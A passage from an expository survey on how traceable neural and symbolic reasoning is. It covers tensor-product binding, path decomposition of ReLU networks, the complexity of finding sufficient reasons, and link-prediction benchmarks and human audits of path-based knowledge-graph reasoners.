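"Mary loves John" gives (4, 2, 3, −1), so the two sentences have different vectors. Simply adding the vectors for John and Mary would give (4, 3) for both.

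Multiplying each pair of numbers in (4, −2, 3, 1) by the lover vector (1, 1), adding within the pair and dividing by 2 recovers the lover. The first pair gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the lover is (1, 2), which is John. The same steps with (1, −1) give (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the result is (3, 1), which is Mary. Both answers are exact, although none of the four numbers stands for John or Mary alone.

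Exact recovery requires the role vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two-dimensional vectors can provide only two such roles. If a structure needs more roles than the vectors have dimensions, its parts interfere with one another. Accuracy then declines gradually, which Smolensky counts as an advantage.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's confusion about who loves whom returns if one adds the vectors for whole sentences. "John loves Mary" plus "Bill loves Sally" gives the same vector as "John loves Sally" plus "Bill loves Mary". Smolensky points out the same problem with strings, where the sum of ax and by equals the sum of ay and bx. Binding each sentence to its own role, such as first clause or second clause, can avoid this but makes the vector larger. With two-dimensional clause roles, the example needs eight numbers instead of four. With fillers of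 100 numbers and roles of 10, one level of structure takes 1,000 numbers, two take 10,000 and three take 100,000.

### What each side still disputes

Smolensky thought that symbols often usefully describe the information in a network, but that the processing itself should satisfy many soft constraints at once, using all the numbers in the vector. On this view, symbolic rules only approximate the processing. Smolensky did not want a network that merely runs a symbolic program, because it might be faster and survive hardware faults but would be "just as brittle".

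Fodor's side had two objections. First, Fodor and Pylyshyn had required a symbol's parts to be physically present and to cause what the system does next. The word "John" is part of the sentence "John loves Mary", but (1, 2) appears nowhere in (4, −2, 3, 1) and has to be calculated. Second, a theory of mind has to explain why it is a law that anything that can represent "John loves the girl" can also represent "the girl loves John". It isn't enough that a network with tensor products can represent both. Hadley, who attributes this second objection to a 1990 paper by Fodor and Brian McLaughlin, thought that if their analysis was correct, probably no existing connectionist system would meet the requirement.

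The second objection sets a standard that is hard to meet even with symbols. A programmer can write a symbolic system that accepts one of those sentences and rejects the other, so symbols guarantee systematic thought only if the theory also limits which rules a mind may have.

The argument did not end in agreement. *On being systematically connectionist* lists several networks proposed as answers to the challenge, but reports no known case of a leading defender of the classical view conceding in print that any of them succeeded. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) argued again that Smolensky's solution did not work. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma: a network that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of thought, and one that explains it by implementing structured symbols offers no alternative to them.

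Which side is right about the mind matters less for traceability. The example shows that a distributed vector can store structure that can be recovered without error, but recovering it required the vectors for lover and loved. Someone with only the numbers (4, −2, 3, 1) could not tell that they concerned two people. When a network learns from data, nobody chooses the role vectors, and the network may not use separate roles at all.

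### Paths through a neural network

A neural network also has literal paths, the chains of connections along which numbers travel from its inputs to its outputs. These paths are easiest to describe in a network that uses the ReLU function. Each unit in such a network adds a constant, called a bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs, then passes on the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

A small network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units, A and B, and one output. A computes x₁ + x₂ − 1, B computes −x₁ + x₂, and each hidden unit outputs 0 if its total is negative. The network's output is 3A + 2B + 1. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, A's total is 2 and B's is −1, so B outputs 0 and the network outputs 3×2 + 2×0 + 1 = 7.

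The same answer comes from adding up paths. B is inactive, so every path through it contributes nothing. The remaining contributions are:

- from x₁ through A: 2 × 1 × 3 = 6
- from x₂ through A: 1 × 1 × 3 = 3
- from A's bias: −1 × 3 = −3
- from the output's own bias: 1

These add up to 7. The method works for a ReLU network of any size, because an active unit passes on its total unchanged and an inactive one passes on nothing. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, define such networks layer by layer, and multiplying out the layers gives the general formula:

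output = Σ (input × product of the weights along the path) + Σ (bias × product of the weights from there to the output)

Both sums include only active paths, those on which every hidden unit is active. A different input can activate different units and so change which paths are included. If the network makes a yes-or-no decision, "output" here means the number it compares with its threshold.

The formula is exact, but the number of paths grows very quickly. A network with 3 inputs, two hidden layers of 4 units and 1 output has 3 × 4 × 4 × 1 = 48 paths from input to output, and 21 more that start at a bias, few enough to list by hand. With ten hidden layers of 1,000 units, there are 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, paths between a single input and a single output. If half the units in each layer are inactive, about 10²⁷ remain. Listing them at a billion per second would take more than twice the age of the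 universe.

The 10³⁰ paths come from only about nine million weights, because each weight belongs to an enormous number of paths. The input, the weights, the biases and the activations of the 10,000 hidden units make a complete record, which is enough to replay the calculation exactly without listing the paths. The same kind of record is possible for language models, although they include operations that this formula does not cover.

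Such a record is complete and faithful, but its steps are not concepts. A step in the graph runs from France to the Euro, while a step in the network might multiply 0.37 by −1.2. Naming the units would not be enough to fix this, because single neurons often take part in several concepts, as *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) points out. A large contribution also does not show that a path is important, because other paths may cancel it. One path may add 500 to the output while another subtracts 499, leaving a net effect of 1.

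### Finding the smallest sufficient reason

If the full calculation is too long to read, a shorter explanation can list only the input features that were enough to settle the decision. Barceló and colleagues give the example of a journal that uses machine learning to accept or reject papers. An author might learn that the system rejected a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 point, and would have done so whatever else the paper contained. Those two features are a sufficient reason. The whole input is always a sufficient reason too, but not a useful one, so the aim is to find the smallest.

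The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find for a linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose an application needs 7 points to pass and has four features, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The procedure counts the features with the most points first and assumes the rest add nothing. The first feature guarantees only 4 points, but the first two guarantee 7, so they are the smallest sufficient reason.

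A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. Every input follows one path from the first question to a decision, so a tree is about as traceable as a model can be. The answers along the path are a sufficient reason for the decision, but they may not be the smallest one. Suppose the journal's tree checks length first and font second, and rejects every paper in a small font. For a long paper in a small font, the path includes both answers, though the font alone was enough. A complete and faithful path can therefore make a feature seem to matter when it didn't. Removing such features is simple here, but Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason in a decision tree is NP-complete in general.

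ReLU networks are harder still, because even checking a proposed reason is difficult. To confirm that certain features are sufficient, one has to show that no combination of the others would change the decision. With 30 other yes-or-no features, there are about a billion combinations. The difficulty comes from the networks' expressive power. A unit that computes 1 − x works as "not", and a unit that adds n yes-or-no inputs and subtracts n − 1 works as "and". Barceló and colleagues use such units to build any logical circuit as a network, so questions about networks can be as hard as questions about logic. Levesque and Brachman found much the same trade-off in symbolic languages.

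Barceló and colleagues compare the three kinds of model on four questions about a single decision:

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these features a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most k features reverse the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
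| If some features are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to "yes"? | #P-complete | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For an NP-complete problem, a correct solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one in polynomial time. Complexity theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder, and would remain difficult even for a computer that could solve any NP problem instantly. They believe that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

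Barceló and colleagues prove that, for a restricted class of networks, finding a small change to the input that reverses the decision is harder with 36 layers than with 6. The proof relies on a standard kind of assumption in complexity theory.

The networks don't beat the other models on any of the four questions, but whether linear models or trees rank higher depends on the question, and can also depend on whether it concerns one decision or all of them. Checking whether a set of features settles one decision is easy for a linear model, but *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that checking whether the same set would settle the decision for every possible input is co-NP-hard, even for a linear model.

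These are all worst-case results. They show that, unless widely held beliefs in complexity theory are wrong, no efficient method works for every network. They don't show that any particular trained network is hard to explain. The worst cases are networks built to contain a difficult logical puzzle, and a network that learned to sort papers may contain no such puzzle. People may also accept a short reason that isn't the shortest.

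The results also don't measure whether people can understand a model, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge. A linear model with 100,000 features counts as easy because a computer can find its smallest sufficient reason quickly, even if that reason contains 40,000 features. A sufficient reason depends only on which inputs lead to which decisions. If a small decision tree and a network with 10³⁰ paths always give the same answers, they have the same sufficient reasons, however differently they reach those answers.

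## How path-based reasoners and embeddings compare on benchmarks

Researchers use link prediction to measure how often a method gets the right answer on an ordinary knowledge graph, which worst-case theory can't show. They hide some of the graph's triples and test whether the method can predict them.

### Link prediction and its scores

A hidden triple such as (Klara, worksAt, BMW) gives two queries: the tail query (Klara, worksAt, ?), which leaves out the second entity, and the head query (?, worksAt, BMW), which leaves out the first. For each query, the model scores and ranks the entities in the graph as possible answers. As Eiter, Soldà and Xia (2026) explain in *Post-Pruning vs. Early Stopping*, evaluators usually remove any other known correct answers before computing the rank, so a model isn't penalized for ranking another BMW employee above Klara.

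Suppose a model ranks the correct answers to three queries 1st, 2nd and 10th. The mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of 1 divided by each rank:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/10) / 3 = 0.53

Hits@k is the share of queries for which the correct answer is ranked in the top k. Here Hits@1 is 1/3, Hits@3 is 2/3 and Hits@10 is 1. MRR is most sensitive to changes near the top of the ranking. Moving the second answer to first place would raise MRR to 0.70, while moving the third answer from 10th to 9th would add less than 0.004. Neither score depends on how the model reached its answer.

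Most comparisons use the knowledge graphs WN18RR and FB15k-237. WN18RR links 40,943 word meanings through 11 types of relation. FB15k-237, a subset of Freebase, has 14,541 entities and 237 types of relation.

### The Path Ranking Algorithm

Ni Lao, Tom Mitchell and William Cohen applied the Path Ranking Algorithm to a large knowledge base in 2011. The algorithm starts with random walks. Suppose the query is Anna's nationality, and in the graph she was born in Lyon and has lived in Lyon and Brussels. A walk from Anna to her birthplace and then to its country always ends in France, while a walk from Anna to a random place of residence and then to its country is equally likely to end in France or Belgium.

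The algorithm uses these probabilities as features. For each relation, it trains a classifier that gives every type of path a weight. If the birthplace path has a weight of 3 and the residence path has a weight of 1 (both invented here), the scores are:

- France: 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5
- Belgium: 3 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

The paths, probabilities and weights together account for the whole score, so anyone can see how much each type of path contributed. They don't show which training examples led to a weight of 3 for birthplaces.

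### AnyBURL's rules

AnyBURL also starts with random walks, but turns them into rules. It might find that Bob lives in the Netherlands, that people speak Dutch in the Netherlands, and that Bob speaks Dutch. AnyBURL then replaces the names with variables to get the rule "if X lives in Z and Y is spoken in Z, then X speaks Y." It samples other cases that fit the "if" part and counts how often the graph contains the conclusion. If the graph contains it in 70 of 100 cases, the rule's confidence is 0.7.

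The count treats a missing fact as a false one. If Maria lives in the Netherlands and speaks Dutch but the graph lists no languages for her, she counts against the rule. AMIE, another rule learner, uses a score that counts a person as a counterexample only if the graph lists at least one language for them.

When several rules lead to the same answer, its score is the highest confidence among them, according to Eiter and colleagues. The trace of an answer can therefore be very short, consisting of one rule, its confidence and the triples that matched it. All of these are readable, and they produced the score. A few rules have no "if" part and predict the same entity for everyone, for example that a person's nationality is American. The trace of an answer from such a rule is complete and faithful, but it contains nothing about the person.

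The rule set as a whole is harder to read. Eiter and colleagues ran AnyBURL for an hour on each graph. Their figures imply about 6.2 million rules for FB15k-237, which they point out is more than an expert could realistically review. But most of the rules add little. On FB15k-237, keeping only the 1% that correctly predict the most training triples lowers the MRR from 0.332 to 0.295. On WN18RR, 64 rules, few enough to read in an afternoon, reach an MRR of 0.418, compared with 0.496 for the full set.

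### MINERVA's agent

*Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (Das, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2017) introduces MINERVA, which trains an agent to walk from the query entity to the answer and doesn't learn an explicit list of rules. At each step, a neural network called the policy takes in the current entity, the relation in the query and a vector that summarises the walk so far, and gives each outgoing link a probability. The agent then picks a link at random according to those probabilities. It can also stay where it is, or undo a mistake by following a link backwards.

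After a fixed number of steps, usually two or three, the agent gets a reward of 1 if it is at the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training makes the choices that led to a reward more likely. To answer a test query, the program keeps the 50 most probable walks and ranks the entities they reach by the walk's probability. It gives every other entity an infinite rank.

One example in the paper is the question of who shared Malala Yousafzai's Nobel Peace Prize. The path goes from Yousafzai to the 2014 prize and then to Kailash Satyarthi. Das and colleagues call such paths an interpretable provenance for the predictions, but each path shows only which links the agent took, not why it took them. A program could also log the probability of every link the agent passed over, which would make a search trace, but the reasons for those probabilities would still be in the network's weights. When Das and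 colleagues removed the vector that summarises the walk, Hits@1 on a graph of family relationships fell by 27 percentage points.

The reward depends only on where the walk ends, so the agent can learn a route that usually leads to the right answer for a bad reason. In *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021) had people label paths from such models, and more than 60% were unreasonable.

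### NBFNet's sum over all paths

A single walk between two entities leaves out the evidence from all the others. The Neural Bellman-Ford Network (NBFNet) combines every path between the two entities up to a certain length. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Bellman-Ford Networks*, start from the same algebra as provenance polynomials, multiplying along each path and adding across alternative paths. They then replace both operations with learned ones, and the variables with vectors.

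Listing every path would take too long. If each entity has about 20 links, roughly the average in FB15k-237, around 64 million six-link paths start from a single entity. NBFNet avoids listing them by working in rounds. It starts with a vector at the query entity, and in each round every entity combines the vectors that arrive from its neighbours. Two paths that meet at the same entity merge there and continue as one, just as ab + cb can be written as (a + c)b. After six rounds, each entity's vector takes in every path of up to six links from the query entity. On FB15k-237, the MRR rose from 0.345 with two rounds to 0.415 with six, but only to 0.416 with eight.

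Once the paths have merged, nobody can recover them individually from the vector. The learned operations also don't satisfy the rules of the algebra, so the final score is not an exact sum with one term for each path. To explain an answer, Zhu and colleagues estimate how much a small change to each link would affect the score, add up these estimates along each path and list the paths with the highest totals.

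For the query about the language of the film *Pearl Harbor*, NBFNet predicts Japanese. The top path goes from the film to the actor Cary-Hiroyuki Tagawa, then to Japan, to the Japanese series *Yu-Gi-Oh!* and finally to the series' language. The second path, which goes from Japan to its official language, is a much better reason for the prediction but has a slightly lower total (0.208 against 0.211). Both paths consist of links in the graph, but the calculation combined them with a very large number of others, so neither path is a record of it.

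### TransE and ComplEx

Embedding models answer link-prediction queries without following paths. Because TransE adds vectors, as in the Paris example, it is bad at symmetric relations. If Anna and Ben are married to each other, starting at Anna and adding the "married to" vector twice has to lead back to Anna. This is only possible if the vector is zero, in which case TransE would rank Anna as her own most likely spouse.

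ComplEx multiplies instead, and its vectors contain complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part (a multiple of i, the square root of −1). At each position in the vectors, it multiplies the first entity's number, the relation's number and the conjugate of the second entity's number (the same number with the sign of its imaginary part reversed). The score is the real part of the sum of these products.

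Suppose each vector is a single number, with Klara as 1 and both BMW and worksAt as i. The score for "Klara works at BMW" is 1 × i × (−i) = 1, and the score for "BMW works at Klara" is i × i × 1 = −1. If all the numbers were real, both statements would get the same score. ComplEx can also represent a symmetric relation by giving it a vector of real numbers.

For either model, the complete record of an answer is vectors and a score, with no intermediate facts. Every training triple may have influenced the vectors, but the vectors include no list of which ones mattered.

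### Head-to-head accuracy

The most thorough recent comparison is *Oracle, will I ever learn?* (Méroué, Gandon and Monnin, 2026). It compares 12 models on head and tail queries, with 20 training runs for each model. The table gives the average MRR for six of them. CoDEx-S is a small graph from Wikidata with 2,034 entities, and ConvE is an embedding model that uses a neural network to score triples.

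| Model | Kind | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | CoDEx-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | Embedding | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| ComplEx | Embedding | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| ConvE | Embedding | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| AnyBURL | Rules | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| MINERVA | Single paths | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| NBFNet | All paths | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

NBFNet is the best of the 12 models on WN18RR and FB15k-237, so using paths doesn't in itself make a model less accurate. The models with the most readable records do worse, though. MINERVA, which prints one path per answer, trails ComplEx on all three graphs. Even NBFNet ranks the correct answer first for only 32% of queries on FB15k-237.

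Settings can make a large difference to scores. AnyBURL scored 0.25 on FB15k-237 with its default settings, but 0.332 in a one-hour run by Eiter and colleagues, which is close to ComplEx's score. Méroué and colleagues ran NBFNet on CoDEx-S with settings from FB15k-237, which may partly explain its lower score there.

Older results need the same caution. In Zhu and colleagues' 2021 comparison on FB15k-237, the Path Ranking Algorithm had an MRR of 0.174, TransE 0.294, ComplEx 0.247 and NBFNet 0.415. ComplEx's MRR rose to 0.35 by 2026, probably because of better-tuned training, since the scoring formula is the same. The 2017 results for MINERVA depended heavily on the task. On the hardest version of a geography test designed to require chains of reasoning, MINERVA scored 95 out of 100 and ComplEx 48, on a measure other than MRR. On the graph of family relationships, ComplEx's MRR was 0.838 and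 MINERVA's was 0.720.

Training the same model again can also change its answers. Méroué and colleagues calculated how well each model would do if one could pick the best of its 20 runs for each query. ConvE's MRR on CoDEx-S would rise from 0.45 to 0.64. AnyBURL's would rise only from 0.30 to 0.31 on CoDEx-S, but from 0.25 to 0.34 on FB15k-237. AMIE's wouldn't change, because AMIE involves no randomness. Reproducing an embedding model's answer therefore requires its trained vectors as well as the method and the data.

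For around a third of the queries, no run of any model ranked the correct answer first. On FB15k-237, the difficulty depended mostly on how common the answer was. The correct answer had typically appeared with the same relation 966 times in the training data for queries that nearly all the models got right, compared with 5 times for queries that none got right. A model can therefore do well on easy queries by naming common answers, without reasoning much about the entity in the question.

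WN18RR has a different shortcut. For 36% of its queries, the relation is symmetric and the training data already contains the same link in reverse. AnyBURL can answer these with one rule. TransE can't represent this pattern, which helps explain why it ranks the correct answer first only 6% of the time on WN18RR.

### Models that transfer to new graphs

TransE and ComplEx need a vector for every entity, so they can't make predictions about a person or company added after training. Rules with variables apply to new entities immediately. *Model Graph Inductive Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) calls this a particular strength of rules, but says their fixed templates limit which patterns they can capture. NBFNet can also handle new entities, because it learns vectors only for relations. In 2021, Zhu and colleagues tested it on four sets of unseen entities from Freebase, ranking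 each correct answer against 50 wrong ones. Its Hits@10 ranged from 0.83 to 0.96, compared with 0.50 to 0.88 for the rule learner RuleN.

New relations are harder to handle, because a rule about livesIn can't be applied to a graph that lacks that relation. *UltRAG* (2026) explains that ULTRA, a model trained on several graphs at once, avoids this problem by representing each relation through its interactions with other relations. For example, capital_of links end at the kind of entity where currency links begin, and that pattern can recur in a graph with entirely different names.

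*Boosting Knowledge Graph Foundation Models via Enhanced Negative Sampling* (2026) compares five such models on 44 graphs without further training on them. ULTRA's average MRR is 0.360. The best model, FLOCK, reaches 0.380, or 0.386 when its training includes false triples that are harder to tell from true ones. Results vary widely between graphs. ULTRA's results in *Neural Message Passing on Structural Interaction Graphs for Fully-Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2026) range from 0.449 on one graph to 0.164 on another in the same group of tests.

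*QORH* (2026) points out that ULTRA's training data includes WN18RR and FB15k-237, and that the standard tests for new entities and relations consist of pieces of those same two graphs. ULTRA may therefore have been trained on some of the test facts. It also passes vectors along links much as NBFNet does, so it transfers to new graphs without producing a list of rules that someone could read.

### The Neural Structural Reasoner

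The Neural Structural Reasoner (NSR) is an attempt from September 2026 to make a neural network's activity readable as a series of reasoning steps. In *Neural Structural Reasoner*, Jia, Pan and Ji (2026) take inspiration from the brain areas involved in navigation and memory. They contrast NSR with models that need a separate explanation afterwards, and write that in NSR "the activation trajectory is the computation".

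NSR has one neuron for each entity, one for each relation and one for each relation's inverse. Further neurons stand for an entity paired with a relation, and for chains of relations. Their example uses Nations, a graph of 14 countries during the Cold War, and the query (Brazil, embassy, ?):

1. The program switches on the "embassy" neuron.
2. Activity spreads to the neurons of relations that often join the same countries. The strongest is the inverse of "weightedunvote", a relation based on voting at the United Nations.
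3. The program switches on the "Brazil" neuron while the voting relation stays active.
4. Together they activate a neuron that pairs the UK with the voting relation, which in turn activates the neuron for the UK.

Each step in NSR's reasoning has a name, and blocking one would change the result. Jia and colleagues tested this by disabling parts of the network. When they disabled the spread of activity between similar relations, the MRR on Nations fell from 0.81 to 0.61. This supports the claim that the activations are the inference, at least for how NSR answers a query.

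In Hinton's terms, NSR uses local representation, so it is closer to a knowledge graph built out of neurons than to a network with distributed representations. Its learning also resembles rule learning. NSR found that an "exportbooks" link followed by a "releconomicaid" link predicts an embassy, with a weight of 0.93. On a fixed graph, the program can calculate such a weight by counting the two-link routes of that type and finding the share whose endpoints also have an embassy link, which is very close to the confidence of a rule in AnyBURL. People can read NSR's representation because of how the network was built, so its success doesn't show that they can read a distributed representation in the same way.

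The trace can also be faithful without giving a good reason for the answer. Countries that vote a certain way at the United Nations may tend to have embassies in each other's capitals, but a UN vote doesn't establish that Brazil has an embassy in the UK. An auditor can at least see that the answer is based on this correlation.

The trace can also be long. In one query about family relationships, the best single path to the correct person scored 0.641, and the best path to a wrong candidate scored 0.662. NSR got the answer right only when it added up the scores of all the paths. The correct person had 132 paths totaling 46.23, while the wrong candidate had 3 totaling 1.55. The full explanation of the answer therefore consists of all 132 paths. Adding the scores can also count the same evidence more than once, as happened with the probabilities in the provenance polynomial, and Jia and colleagues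 warn that the totals are not probabilities.

The accuracy results are mixed. These are MRRs from their main comparison, which uses tail queries only:

| Model | Nations | Kinship | YAGO3-10 | FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSR | 0.814 | 0.652 | 0.589 | 0.365 |
| AnyBURL | 0.799 | 0.677 | 0.559 | 0.332 |
| ConvE | 0.803 | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.410 |
| NBFNet | 0.748 | 0.745 | 0.495 | 0.511 |

NSR beats NBFNet on Nations and on YAGO3-10, a graph of more than a million facts about people, places and organisations. It scores well below NBFNet on FB15k-237 and on Kinship, the graph of family relationships. AMIE beats both systems on Nations, with 0.856. On WN18RR, NSR scores 0.472, behind AnyBURL at 0.566 and NBFNet at 0.598.

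NSR's lead over AnyBURL on FB15k-237 may not be real. Jia and colleagues took AnyBURL's score of 0.332 from its official results instead of running it themselves, and that score matches the one Eiter and colleagues got on head and tail queries together. Tail queries alone are easier on this graph, where NBFNet scores 0.511 on them and about 0.41 on both kinds together.

NSR does best on tests where chaining relations helps. It answered all 24 queries correctly in a geography test where the program has to work out a country's continent from its neighbours and regions. It also scored 0.953 on a family graph that Jia and colleagues built to test such chains, although DistMult, a simpler relative of ComplEx, scored 0.941. Disabling chains cut NSR's score by 0.48 on the family graph but by only 0.03 on Nations, where NSR mostly replaces one relation with a similar one, as it did for Brazil's embassy.

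### What the benchmarks leave out

Real knowledge graphs are missing many more links than the usual benchmarks, and a path-based reasoner can't follow a missing link. In *SQUIRE*, Bai, Lv and colleagues (2022) measured the effect by deleting 80% of the training triples in FB15k-237. On tail queries, MRR fell by 40% for the embedding model ConvE (from 0.438 to 0.264) and by 55% for the path-based MINERVA (from 0.275 to 0.123).

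Their own model, SQUIRE, reached 0.249 on the reduced graph. It generates a path one item at a time, much as a language model generates a sentence, and can include links that aren't in the graph. This makes it more accurate than MINERVA but makes its paths less reliable as records. If a path links Albert to Elsa as his spouse, that link may be a stored fact with a source or a prediction by the network. A reader has to look up each link to find out which.

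Every query also has an answer, because researchers create each query by hiding a triple that was already in the graph. A model gets no credit for recognising that a question has no answer or that the graph doesn't contain enough evidence. A true answer that nobody has entered in the graph counts as wrong.

Most of the tests contain no ordinary language. The query already names the right entity and relation, so a model doesn't have to identify whether "Paris" means the city or a person, or which relation a question is about. Das and colleagues also tested MINERVA on questions about films, such as "Which is a film written by Herb Freed?", and it got 96.7% right. But the questions came from templates, simple text matching could find the entity, and each question could be answered by following one link. Language models can turn more freely worded questions into graph queries, but link-prediction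 scores don't measure that step.

These benchmarks can test only knowledge that someone has written as triples. They exclude statements that don't fit into a triple, such as "either Bill or George is a parent of Sue", and most of what an experienced nurse or mechanic knows but has never written down. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that NSR needs someone to specify the entities and relations beforehand, and suggest adding networks that extract them from text or perception. An extraction mistake would put a false premise at the start of a path, even if every later step was correct.

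## Whether people find recorded paths reasonable and useful

Link-prediction scores depend on whether an answer is correct, regardless of the path that led to it. Researchers have therefore asked people to rate whether the paths make sense. They have also tested whether seeing a path helps people decide when to believe a prediction.

### An audit of 16 million paths

In their 2021 audit, Lv and colleagues used a graph from Wikidata with 15,817 entities, 182 relations and 176,524 triples. They set aside 5% of the triples as test queries and searched for every path of up to three links between the two entities in each. This gave about 16 million paths, too many to read, so they replaced the entities with variables, which reduced the paths to 96,019 rules. They assumed that whether a path makes sense depends mostly on its relations, not on the particular people or places along it.

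That was still too many, so the team ran AnyBURL on the graph and had people rate only the 15,458 rules with a confidence of at least 0.01. These rules cover 14.8 million of the paths. The team gave the other rules default scores of 0.005 or 0.069, based on samples that experts had rated.

Annotators marked up to ten real paths for each of the 15,458 rules, 102,694 paths in total, as reasonable (1 point), partly reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). Each rule's score is the average for its paths. Under one rule, people play the instrument their occupation uses. Its path from Sheryl Crow to guitarist to guitar scored 1. Under another, a film's cast includes the producer's spouse. That rule scored 0, although it correctly puts Julie Andrews in *Victor/Victoria*, which her husband Blake Edwards produced.

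The ratings are not entirely consistent. Carly Simon's path also goes through guitarist to guitar, but it scored only 0.5.

### Path recall and interpretability

Lv and colleagues define three measures:

- Path recall is the share of test triples for which the model finds at least one path to the correct answer.
- Local interpretability is the average score of the model's top-ranked path to the correct answer, counting only the triples for which it finds one.
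- Global interpretability is path recall multiplied by local interpretability.

For AnyBURL, this gives 0.989 × 0.384 = 0.380, or 38.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. The table's last column comes from a separate check, described below.

| Model | Path recall | Local | Global | Global, rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralLP | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| MINERVA | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 | 25.3 |
| RuleGuider | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 | 30.1 |
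| AMIE+ | 77.0 | 42.1 | 32.4 | 26.5 |
| AnyBURL | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 | 35.9 |
| Upper bound | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 | – |

NeuralLP, which learns rules with a neural network, has the best local interpretability score because it uses only high-confidence rules. This score can be misleading, since NeuralLP finds a path for only about one triple in ten. RuleGuider is the best of the multi-hop models, which walk through the graph as MINERVA does. Its training also rewards it for following rules that AnyBURL found.

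The upper bound is the score of an imaginary model that always picks the best-rated path in the graph. The paper reports that the best multi-hop model is "51.7% lower" than this bound, which is a relative gap: (63.4 − 30.6) / 63.4 = 51.7%. It does not mean that 51.7% of the paths were bad. By the same calculation, AnyBURL is 40% below the bound. The bound is well below 100 because the graph often has no fully reasonable path of three links or fewer, so the graph is partly responsible for the models' low scores.

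To check their shortcuts, the team had people directly rate 300 paths from each model. The global scores changed by 1.8 points on average, and AnyBURL stayed in first place. But MINERVA gained 5.5 points and AMIE+ lost 5.9, so small differences between models mean little. Using AnyBURL's confidence scores in place of human ratings worked much worse, with an average error of 11.8 points, which suggests that how often a rule holds is a poor guide to whether people accept it as a reason.

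All of these scores concern paths to correct answers. A model loses nothing for producing a convincing path to a wrong one.

### How Chuck Connors died

One query in the audit is for the manner of death of the actor Chuck Connors. A multi-hop model correctly answers "natural causes", but its path goes through places of birth and death in Los Angeles. Lv and colleagues explain that many people in the graph were born and died in Los Angeles, and that natural causes are the most common manner of death. A path through the city therefore often ends at the right answer.

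The model did follow this route, so the record is accurate. But the route reflects a correlation and gives no reason to think that Connors died naturally. It would also lead to natural causes for someone murdered in Los Angeles. A reader of the record can at least notice the problem, as with NSR's prediction about Brazil's embassy.

The annotators in the audit judged only whether paths were plausible, so a high score would not show that a model had used the path. The low scores are still informative for a model like MINERVA, which reaches its answers by walking these paths. They show that a path can accurately record how the model reached an answer and still not give people a reason they accept.

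*SalKG* (2021) compares how much paths influence a model's answers with how useful people find those paths. The model answers common-sense questions using a knowledge graph, and a separate calculation estimates how much each path influenced its answer. People rated the most influential path, a middling one and the least influential one. The average ratings were similar, with the middling paths slightly ahead. Asking people which path makes most sense would therefore be a poor way to identify the one the model relied on.

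### Later audits

In 2022, Bai and colleagues used the same three-point scale to rate paths on FB15k-237. MINERVA's paths averaged 12.5 out of 100, and those of their own model, SQUIRE, averaged 20.8. Only 2.1% of MINERVA's paths and 7.3% of SQUIRE's were fully reasonable. They also found that more than 70% of the queries had no reasonable path in the graph for any model to find, because relevant entities or links were missing.

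A stricter test is whether a path contains the relations that the question asks about. Ling and Xu (2026), in *Beyond Reachability*, give the example of asking which diseases are associated with the proteins that the drug imatinib targets. One path answers the question by going from imatinib to the protein ABL1 and then to chronic myeloid leukaemia. Another reaches the same disease through a contraindication, a link meaning that a drug is unsuitable for patients with some condition, so the path does not support the answer even though the answer is right. Ling and Xu call such paths "reachable-but-invalid". They use independent annotation, not their system's own score, to decide whether a path is valid.

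The reference paths in a benchmark can be odd too. *How Benchmark Graph Construction Shapes Multi-Hop KG Navigation* (2026) examines PathQuestion, a set of questions with a reference path for each answer. Of its 7,106 paths, 36.7% return to an entity they have already visited, as do 68.7% of the 2,625 paths in a companion set. Many of these paths double back immediately, for example from a woman to her husband and back to her. A system can match such a path without producing a useful argument.

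Some researchers measure explanations without asking people. Castellano Ontiveros, Bonabi Mobaraki and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Link Prediction via Neural-Symbolic Reasoning*, criticise earlier work for testing accuracy and neglecting the quality of explanations. One of their measures, coherence, is the share of queries on which their system and an embedding model give the same top answer. But two models can agree for bad reasons. One rule in their tests places a country on the same continent as its neighbour. It gives a correct proof that Djibouti is in Africa, because neighbouring Somalia is, but it would also put Egypt in Asia because Egypt borders Israel.

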